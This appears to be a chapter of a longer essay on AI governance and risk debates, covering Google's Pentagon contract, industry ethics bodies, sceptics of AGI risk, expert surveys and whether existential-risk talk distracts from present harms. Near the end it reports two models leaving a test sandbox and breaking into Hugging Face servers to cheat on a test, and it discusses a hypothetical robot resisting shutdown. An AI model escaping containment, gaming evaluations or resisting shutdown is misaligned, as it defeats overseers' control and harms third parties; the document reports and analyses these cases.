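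In spring 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The contract states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this does not bind the Pentagon. Google must also adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, pointed out publicly that Google could not veto any use. Hundreds of employees signed a letter against the deal, but as of early May Google had not changed its position.

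DeepMind is still on the list of organisations that promised not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but it supplies a model to a customer whose uses of it Google can't veto. DeepMind may not have broken the promise yet. One of its researchers told Nolan that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run inside a drone, but he worried about what the same terms would allow with later models.

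Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, said layoffs had weakened employees since 2018 and that companies hoped AI would replace some of them. Google had also closed its internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that employees used to organise. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, so a Google employee who resigned in protest had fewer places to go. Anthropic refused them, and the Pentagon ordered the armed forces and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. It also labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic was challenging in court. Google had risked one contract by refusing in 2018, but a company that refused in 2026 could also lose its other customers.

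The technology also made protest harder. Maven needed engineers to do specific work for the Pentagon, and they could refuse. The Pentagon could use Gemini, which already existed, without anyone at DeepMind starting a military project, so withholding labour would have meant refusing to work on Google's main product. The best researchers are still scarce, and Meta reportedly offered a few of them more than $100 million each in 2025, but these few would have to agree with one another to use their power. Belfield's conditions of scarcity and unity mostly no longer hold for ordinary employees.

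### The Partnership on AI and Google's ethics council

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to agree on good practice across the industry. Suleyman and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz were its first chairs, and Apple joined a few months later. Half the board seats went to people from outside the companies, including Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts. By 2020 the Partnership had more than 90 member companies and non-profits. Its founders said it did not intend to lobby governments, and its members committed to opposing uses of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights.

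The Partnership's 2019 report on risk scores in American criminal courts, the subject of the COMPAS dispute, set ten minimum requirements and found that existing tools generally did not meet them. But none of the founding companies made its money selling risk scores to courts, and civil society members doubted that the Partnership could be as blunt about its founders' own products.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote that civil society had a shrinking role, and that it had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes or get them to consult outside groups systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on face recognition for mass surveillance, which the Partnership as a whole was unlikely to support. Baidu, the Partnership's only large Chinese member, had left earlier that year. An organisation that works by agreement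 between companies and their critics is much less likely to recommend that a member stop selling something than to recommend better documentation.

In March 2019, Google announced its own council of eight outside members, who were to meet four times that year and advise on hard cases under its AI principles. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. The most controversial member was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, who had opposed legal protections for transgender people and whose foundation disputed mainstream climate science. Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy, withdrew within days. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for James's removal. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

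Conservatives took this as proof that Google's staff would not tolerate their views, and Google had a reason to include a conservative because its users hold all political opinions. But a better choice of members would not have fixed the council's weaknesses. It had no clear powers and no say over its own membership, and Google could have ignored the advice it would have given in private.

### The spread of principles

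By 2019 there were so many sets of AI principles, including the Asilomar list, that researchers began to compare them. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich published the most widely cited comparison, "The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines", in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that September. They searched the web and existing collections, followed references between documents, and found 84 documents, 88% of them published after 2016. Companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and Britain. None came from an individual African or South American country, though the search favoured documents in English.

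The three researchers then coded the text by hand and grouped the results under eleven principles.

| Principle | Documents that mention it (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Doing good | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

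No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but the first five appeared in more than half. Documents that shared a principle still differed on what it meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. In some, justice meant removing bias from data, while in others it meant sharing AI's benefits fairly or protecting workers. Northpointe and ProPublica could both have signed a principle of fairness and still disagreed about whether COMPAS was fair.

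### Ethics washing and the reply to it

Critics used the term "ethics washing" for publishing principles or funding ethics research to look responsible and avoid regulation. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, made the charge in *The Intercept* in December 2019. He distinguished three approaches: leaving ethics voluntary, moderate rules that ask for technical adjustments, and strict laws that limit or ban a technology. He argued that companies support the first two to avoid the third. Google's behaviour since 2018 partly supports him, because the company easily removed a voluntary promise on weapons once it became inconvenient, while repealing a law would have taken a public vote.

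There is also some evidence that written ethics codes do little by themselves. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and two colleagues gave 168 software engineering students and professional developers eleven short scenarios about ethical decisions at work. Some participants first read the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, but their answers did not differ noticeably from the others'. The experiment tested what people say they would do after one reading, so a company that builds a code into its reviews and promotions might get a different result.

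Defenders of company principles answer that principles come before rules. Their usual example is American medical research, where a national commission set out three principles for research on human subjects in the 1979 Belmont Report, and federal regulations based on them followed within a few years. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, replied in 2019 that medicine already had a shared aim, a legal duty to the patient and licensing bodies that could punish a doctor. He argued that AI developers have none of these, so the same principles are likely to achieve less.

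In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts, many of them from industry, to write ethics guidelines for AI. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the few ethicists in the group, worked on a list of uses that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He wrote in April 2019 that industry representatives had objected to calling these uses "red lines", and that the published guidelines mentioned only "critical concerns". He called the process ethics washing, though he also thought the guidelines were the best anyone had produced so far.

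EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager indicated that a law would build on the group's work, and the AI Act of 2024 did. The Act's ban on social scoring took effect on 2 February 2025, two days before Google deleted its promises on weapons and surveillance. But the Act does not apply to military systems, so Metzinger's red line on weapons still depends on the UN talks and on voluntary promises by companies.

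## The researchers who thought the alarm misplaced

Metzinger and the other critics of company principles thought promises about AI were too weak, but Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun, Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni thought the public was already too frightened of AI. All four had spent years building AI systems and knew how easily those systems failed.

The sceptics made three claims that people often treated as one in public debate: that AGI was a long way off, that nobody could do useful safety research on it yet, and that it was unlikely to wipe out humanity even if someone built it. A person can hold any of these without the others. Russell, for example, thought AGI was probably decades away but still wanted safety research to start.

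### How far off AGI was

In early 2015 Ng, who had led Google's deep learning project and was by then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the sceptics their best-known line. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He pointed out that translation programs had read nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people. He concluded that people learn very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly new ideas. He said an AI that turned evil might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

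Ng's example was good evidence that machines learned inefficiently, but weaker evidence about what they could eventually learn, because an inefficient learner may still acquire a skill if it has enough data and computing power.

Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, listed common errors of prediction in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). One is to assume that a program has the general knowledge of a person who can do the same task. A program in 2017 could caption a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park without any information about how far a Frisbee flies or whether people eat one. Another error is to assume that fast growth continues. The storage of a $400 iPod rose from 10 to 160 gigabytes between 2002 and 2007. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but growth stopped once people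 could carry all the music they wanted. Brooks also objected to arguments about a future machine so powerful that no limit applies to it, because nobody can refute such arguments.

Five weeks later Yudkowsky argued in an essay that an expert's sense that something is far off is weak evidence that it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Yudkowsky had also asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. One chose Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Programs at the time got 50% to 60% of them right, and he was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90%. They reached about 90% in 2019, shortly after the two years ended. Yudkowsky had chosen cases that suited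 his argument, and Brooks could have listed as many in which the optimists were wrong.

Two books of 2019 made the case at length. In *Rebooting AI*, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that deep learning finds statistical patterns but lacks common sense about time, space and cause. They wanted to combine it with older methods that represent knowledge explicitly. They worried more that people would trust unreliable machines than that machines would become too clever. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, Melanie Mitchell described a network that one of her students had trained to tell whether a photograph contained an animal. It did well partly because it had learned that photographs of animals usually have blurred backgrounds. She thought human-level AI was very far away.

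Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had published the main counter-argument in March 2019. He wrote that researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into programs for chess, Go and speech recognition, only to be beaten by simpler methods that used more computing power. If that pattern held, the missing common sense might come from scale, though nobody could show this at the time.

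### Whether anyone could start early

Ng's second point was that working on the problem was "just not productive" yet. LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, told an interviewer that same February that some dangers were so distant that people could write science fiction about them but had no reason to worry yet. The argument is serious, because an engineer of 1850 who wanted to prevent air crashes would not have known whether aircraft would flap their wings, and most of his precautions would have been useless.

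The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had answered it two months earlier. Its two writers expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted research to begin because they thought it would take several decades, much as managing climate change does. In Russell's later version of Ng's analogy, the world's governments and companies are already preparing to move everyone to Mars, and nobody has considered what people will breathe there.

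Russell's version of the Mars analogy is better in one respect, because companies were openly trying to build AGI and nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars. It still doesn't show that anyone knew how to begin. People planning a Mars colony know that humans need oxygen, but safety researchers did not know what kind of machine they were planning for.

The practical disagreement was smaller than the rhetoric suggested. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander listed prominent AI researchers who took the danger seriously, and he doubted that there were two opposed camps. He wrote that the sceptics thought a few bright people should look into the problem but nobody should panic, and that their opponents thought much the same.

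### Whether a superintelligence would be dangerous

Besides saying that the danger was distant, LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this case in *Scientific American* in September 2019. In their view, humans have that wish because they evolved as social animals competing for rank, and a machine would have it only if somebody built it in.

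This misses Bostrom's argument, which doesn't require the machine to have such a wish. Russell pointed this out a few weeks later in a long public exchange on Facebook, using the example of a robot that resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee. LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to build a powerful machine with that objective and no safeguards. He expected engineers to add safeguards and correct them when they failed, as legislators correct laws.

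In his reply, LeCun assumes that early failures will be visible and small enough to fix, but they would not be in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

Mitchell made a different objection that October in the *New York Times*, in discussing Russell's *Human Compatible*. She doubted that a superintelligent machine could lack the common sense to see that its instructions were not meant literally. Davis had said something similar in 2015, and Bostrom's answer to both was that a machine can understand what people meant without caring.

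### The price of alarm

Some sceptics thought the warnings did harm. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours rapid innovation, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", by which it meant Musk, Hawking and others. ITIF (2016) reported that they had won 27% of a public vote among ten nominees, including the campaign to ban killer robots. Its president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite and that few people invested as much in AI as Musk did. He complained that doomsday stories frighten policymakers and the public, who then support less research.

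AI researchers had reason to fear losing support. Governments and companies cut AI funding sharply in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods known as AI winters, after the field had promised more than it could deliver. If the sceptics are right, warnings of superintelligence also exaggerate what AI can do and could lead to the same disappointment. Ng added that talk of evil robots distracted from a more serious problem, the loss of jobs.

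ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* replied that not all innovation is good. Allan Dafoe and Russell gave a fuller answer later that year, arguing that engineers who study how a nuclear power station might melt down are not ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity.

The collapse of funding did not happen. The One Hundred Year Study's latest report, published in November 2026, calls investment in AI infrastructure unprecedented in scale and speed, according to Smith's *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (2026). Public support is weaker. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) cites Pew Research Center figures in which 56% of experts but only 17% of the American public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. Atkinson might call that a vindication, but the same article mentions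 fraud, faked images and lost jobs, which are reasons for pessimism unrelated to extinction.

### The One Hundred Year Study

Mainstream researchers also founded a long-term institute of their own. In 2014 Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, persuaded Stanford University to host a study of AI's effects that would last at least a century. A standing committee would appoint a new panel about every five years. GeekWire reported that Horvitz and his wife paid for the study.

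Horvitz's founding memo, *Reflections and Framing* (2014), listed 18 topics, from privacy to the philosophy of mind. One was the loss of control of AI systems, including the rise of a superintelligence that threatened humanity. He wanted researchers to find out whether such outcomes were possible and how to make them less likely. He also thought that even unwarranted anxieties should be addressed, and that studies might calm them by showing that the feared outcome could not happen. A separate topic was the risk that premature anxiety would slow or stop useful research. He thought people were already dying because of delays in bringing AI into hospitals and cars, and that these delays would probably continue to matter more than the dangers people had raised.

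Horvitz himself thought people would not lose control. "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen," he said in IT Pro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom*. But Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns* records that he and Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, also wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating the possibility, even if they judge the risk very small and distant. This position is more careful than Ng's and close to the request in the January 2015 letter.

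AI100's first panel had 17 members, among them Brooks, Etzioni and Ryan Calo, who was about to publish the "blind spot" article with Kate Crawford. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), covered eight areas of life in a typical North American city over fifteen years. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* opens by dismissing the frightening AI of films as fiction and states that no race of superhuman robots is "on the horizon or probably even possible". The panel thought poorly informed regulation that stifled innovation would be a "tragic mistake".

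In comments that the website gotcha! reprinted, Tegmark called the claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible controversial. Russell agreed that AI was no imminent threat but questioned whether the panel was too optimistic. They had a point about the evidence, since the panel gave no argument for its verdict and nothing in a fifteen-year study of transport, schools and hospitals bears on whether superintelligence is possible. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) explains that the panel deliberately gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. This made the report sober, but it also means that the panel's conclusions are not evidence against the extreme views it discounted from the start.

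### Surveys of the experts

Both sides said that most experts agreed with them, and both had surveys to cite. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported the survey from 2012 and 2013 that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*. In March 2016 Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had AAAI poll its fellows, senior researchers honoured for sustained work. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the question and the answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a survey of researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015.

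| Survey | People asked | Replies | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549, in four groups | 170 (31%) | By what year is there a 50% chance that machines can do most professions as well as a typical person? | Median 2040; among the 100 most cited authors, 2050 |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 193 AAAI fellows | 80 (41%) | When will we achieve superintelligence? | Within 10 years 0%; 10–25 years 7.5%; more than 25 years 67.5%; never 25% |
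| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 1,634 conference authors | 352 (21%) | How likely is it, by a given year, that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% within 45 years |

Etzioni published his results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so 92.5% of the fellows appeared to agree with him.

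Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. Bostrom also thought his own survey's dates were too early, and his book does not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. That figure comes from adding up the same answers differently and is only slightly fairer, because expecting something eventually is not the same as thinking it inevitable.

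Dafoe and Russell then cited Bostrom's survey as the better one. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. But only 29 of the 100 replied, so "more than half" may be as few as 15 people. The survey's "on balance bad" category could also cover mass unemployment. On average, the 29 put the probability of existential catastrophe at 8%.

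Müller and Bostrom's headline finding, that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, had a similar problem. Respondents from two conferences, one on AGI and one on the philosophy of AI, gave average estimates of 36% and 35%, compared with 21% for the most-cited researchers and 19% for members of the Greek AI association. The AGI group had the highest response rate, so it had the most weight in the total.

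People who found the subject silly may also have declined to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three answers, too few to show whether the missing replies had skewed the results. Toby Walsh tried to correct the sample in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) by questioning a larger group of AI and robotics researchers, including Brooks and Hinton. According to Grace and colleagues, the median date in his survey was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

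In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents read an excerpt from Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI might pursue the wrong goal. About 70% said it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% said working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. About 8% said it was more valuable. Most respondents thus accepted Russell's argument but, like Ng, did not see the problem as a priority yet. Half thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

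### What events have tested

The strongest claims that AGI was far off have fared badly. Few people now defend Ng's "hundreds of years", and the main advances since then did not need the change of method he expected. According to Smith, the 2026 panel of the One Hundred Year Study, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, attributes them mainly to ever more data and computing power. The panel adds that this approach is now running into limits. It also lists mathematics and software development among the fields that people had thought beyond AI's reach. Horvitz's first panel had written that each application needed years of careful, unique construction, but one language model now performs hundreds of tasks.

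In 2016 Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers, who expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for students. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student had scored 90. The same researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. That year a leading research robot folded 30 to 40 garments an hour. The researchers greatly underestimated progress in mathematics and overestimated progress in robots that handle objects, which is roughly the bias Brooks had warned of.

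The weaker claim, that AGI is still decades away, remains a common expert opinion. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 296 machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. When Grace and others surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, using their own stricter definition, the date for even odds was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in their 2022 survey. In an AAAI survey published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. No fellow in Etzioni's poll expected superintelligence within ten years, and nobody had built it when that period ended in March 2026.

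The sceptics have mostly kept their view. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that "we are not on the verge" of eliminating coding as a job or of replacing truck drivers worldwide (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). LeCun left Meta, Facebook's parent company, late that year to start a company based on his belief that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. In 2023 Ng accused large companies of spreading fear of extinction to win rules that would hurt their open-source competitors. Marcus still thought deep learning was unreliable, but in March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. He had not changed his mind about AGI, since an unreliable machine can also be dangerous.

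The evidence partly supports both sides on whether early safety work was useless. MIRI's mathematics of idealised agents produced little that anyone uses. But in 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person compare pairs of short video clips about 900 times. Later researchers used the same method to train chatbots to follow instructions. Ng was therefore too pessimistic, but the early work that lasted was done on learning systems that already existed, which partly supports his point.

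The claim that extinction is unlikely remains untested, because someone who put the risk at 5% and someone who put it at zero would both have expected to be alive in 2026. Events so far are evidence only about individual steps in the argument over extinction. In July 2026, Infobae reports, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left the isolated environment where it was testing them and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The models were trying to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to break in.

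The break-in resembles Russell's coffee robot more than anything Ng or LeCun described in the 2010s, because the models did harm in pursuit of a score, without any drive to dominate. It also resembles what Brooks predicted in 2017, that people would meet moderately dangerous machines long before a superintelligence and would learn from them. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability without the usual safeguards, so the break-in is better evidence of what they would do for a high score than of how they behave in ordinary use.

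## Did concern about the far future draw attention from present harm?

In June 2016 Kate Crawford wrote in the *New York Times* that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and "spawned a multitude of conferences". She called the warnings "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", meaning software that discriminated by race and sex. That October, Baum (2016) reported that many people in AI had also responded poorly to the attention superintelligence was getting. Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and the editors of *Nature* repeated the charge after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

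### Three claims and a reply

The distraction argument combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Donors, governments and companies gave money to research on future AI that they would otherwise have given to work on present harm.
- The public, journalists and politicians paid less attention to present harm because they were hearing about extinction.
- Researchers who would have studied discrimination or surveillance worked on superintelligence instead.

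Concern about present harm and concern about the far future rose together in the 2010s. The first fairness workshop took place in the year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and AI Now opened in the year of the Asilomar principles. People who reject the argument usually point to this, but it doesn't refute the argument, which is about what would have happened otherwise. Spending on present harm could have followed the same path whether talk of extinction reduced it or increased it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it rose from £10 million to £30 million while spending on future AI also grew. If it would have reached £40 million without the talk of extinction, the talk cost the field £10 million. But the talk would have added £10 million if Musk and Hawking made funders curious about AI in general and spending would otherwise have reached only £20 million.

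*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the argument as it commonly appears in the press: talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues doubted each of these claims. ChatGPT explains the surge of investment after 2022 more simply than talk of extinction does. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophes caused by the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues conceded that there are some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about present harm might make companies remove prejudice from their training data, which might do little about a machine with the wrong goals.

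Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), so he has an interest in the answer, but the examples are easy to check. They show that politicians can attend to both concerns, though not how much more they would have done about present harm if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Officials who took an interest in AI in the 2010s mostly gave priority to present concerns. Many speakers at the White House workshops of 2016 wanted to put short-term concerns ahead of AGI. None of the eleven principles that Jobin and her colleagues found in AI guidelines was specific to superintelligence. The critics have a stronger case with the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which even Swoboda and colleagues agree emphasised existential risk. Wang (2024) reports in *Contesting AI Safety* that Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, objected to this emphasis. She asked whether, when an abusive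 partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes, that is not "existential for her".

### Public attention

Stories about superintelligence may draw attention from other subjects because they are easy to tell. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Tegmark's and Bostrom's books contained "wonderful stories" that made the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk might lie elsewhere. This is plausible, but it is one expert's impression of how the public thinks.

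Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. In the main groups, each participant read five headlines with short introductions about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

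Hoes and Gilardi surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read headlines about AI causing extinction. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. If extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should give these harms lower ratings than those who did not.

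| Rating | Study (2024) | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
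| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment was necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all of them were false, about three or four would still pass an unadjusted test by chance.

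The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five, but had no consistent effect on their views of immediate harm. One result from May does suggest distraction. People who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The June study did not find this fall, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one from each category. Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

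The experiments are good evidence against the claim that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about bias, but much weaker evidence about the 2010s. Participants read five headlines once, whereas newspaper readers of that decade saw such headlines for years. The 2024 control group had lived through those years too, so comparing other participants with it can't show any effect those years had on everyone.

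Participants rating dangers can also give every one ten out of ten, while an editor filling a front page or a committee with time for one hearing has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings, which do force a choice, in the first two studies, but their article gives effect sizes only for ratings. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happened to funding, expertise and the agendas of institutions and regulators.

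Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, found that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that public concern rose more when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction was unlikely to draw much public attention away from present harm, though its effect on ministers may have been different.

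### Researchers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety researchers and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. They searched these for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model discard papers about neither subject, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

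Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matched terms that were safety terms rather than ethics terms. A paper that matched only safety terms scored 1, one that matched only ethics terms scored 0, and anything in between counted as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

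The main finding was that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two people in the same camp. The camps were of similar size, so the figure would have been about half if people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp.

The figure probably overstates the divide, because part of it comes from how Roytburg and Miller labelled people. If two students write two papers on chatbot security together and nothing else, both count as safety researchers because of those papers, so the link between them necessarily counts as a link within the safety camp. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels among the authors to check that their result was not due to chance, but this doesn't correct the problem, because shuffling breaks the connection between a person's label and that person's papers.

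The 83.1% figure is also of little use for understanding people who do both kinds of work, and 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had mixed records. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stayed within their own camp. These percentages produce exactly 83.1% overall if the network contains only safety and ethics researchers, so they must have either left the mixed authors out or assigned each one to a camp. Either way, the claim that four in five collaborations are between exclusive specialists does not describe half the people they studied.

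Their abstract adds that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, though according to their results the 5% refers to authors, not papers. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and the best-connected 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of the chains. When they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the same 5% appeared on 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most of the network whatever the labels are, so the figure is hardly evidence of a gap between safety and ethics. A better measure is the share of safety–ethics pairs connected by a chain of at most five links. It was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% under random labels, a real but fairly modest separation.

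Even a complete separation would not show that one camp took researchers from the other. Heart surgeons and dentists seldom write papers together, but that does not mean dentistry takes staff from heart surgery. Separation may even make competition less likely. If safety research recruits mostly from mathematics and philosophy while ethics research recruits from law and sociology, the two are not hiring the same people. Testing for competition would require following doctoral students through the 2010s to find out whether those who chose safety had been considering work on discrimination or privacy, or comparing departments that received money for safety with similar ones that did not.

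Roytburg and Miller suggested that the resentment behind the distraction argument helps to explain why the camps work separately, but they did not set out to test the argument itself. Their data also start in 2020, after most of the institutes had opened. The nearly equal totals at least show that research on ethics was not disappearing, and the number of papers on both subjects together rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

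### Money

The claim that concern about the far future drew money away from present harm is the easiest to test directly, since grants leave records, but it has the thinnest evidence. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that searches for AI ethics had grown or held steady and that organisations working on it were still receiving funds. This rules out a collapse in interest or funding, but both might have grown faster without concern about the far future.

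A proper test would require a list of grants for each concern, by funder and year from about 2010, and an estimate of what each funder would have supported otherwise. The most telling case would be a funder that cut its support for work on present harm when it began to support safety. Comparing totals would not be enough, because a donor who gives a hundred times more to safety than to ethics has not reduced funding for ethics if the money would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

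Without concern about advanced AI, many of its donors would probably have given to other far-future causes rather than to work on present harm from AI. Baum (2018) pointed out in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* that for people who care most about the far future, advanced AI competes with nuclear war and global warming, not with near-term AI. Such a donor who had never heard of Bostrom would have been more likely to pay for research on pandemics than for an audit of COMPAS. Concern about the far future is more likely to take money from work on present harm where one budget covers both, as it may in a university, a government research agency or a company's ethics department.

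### Attempts to join the two concerns

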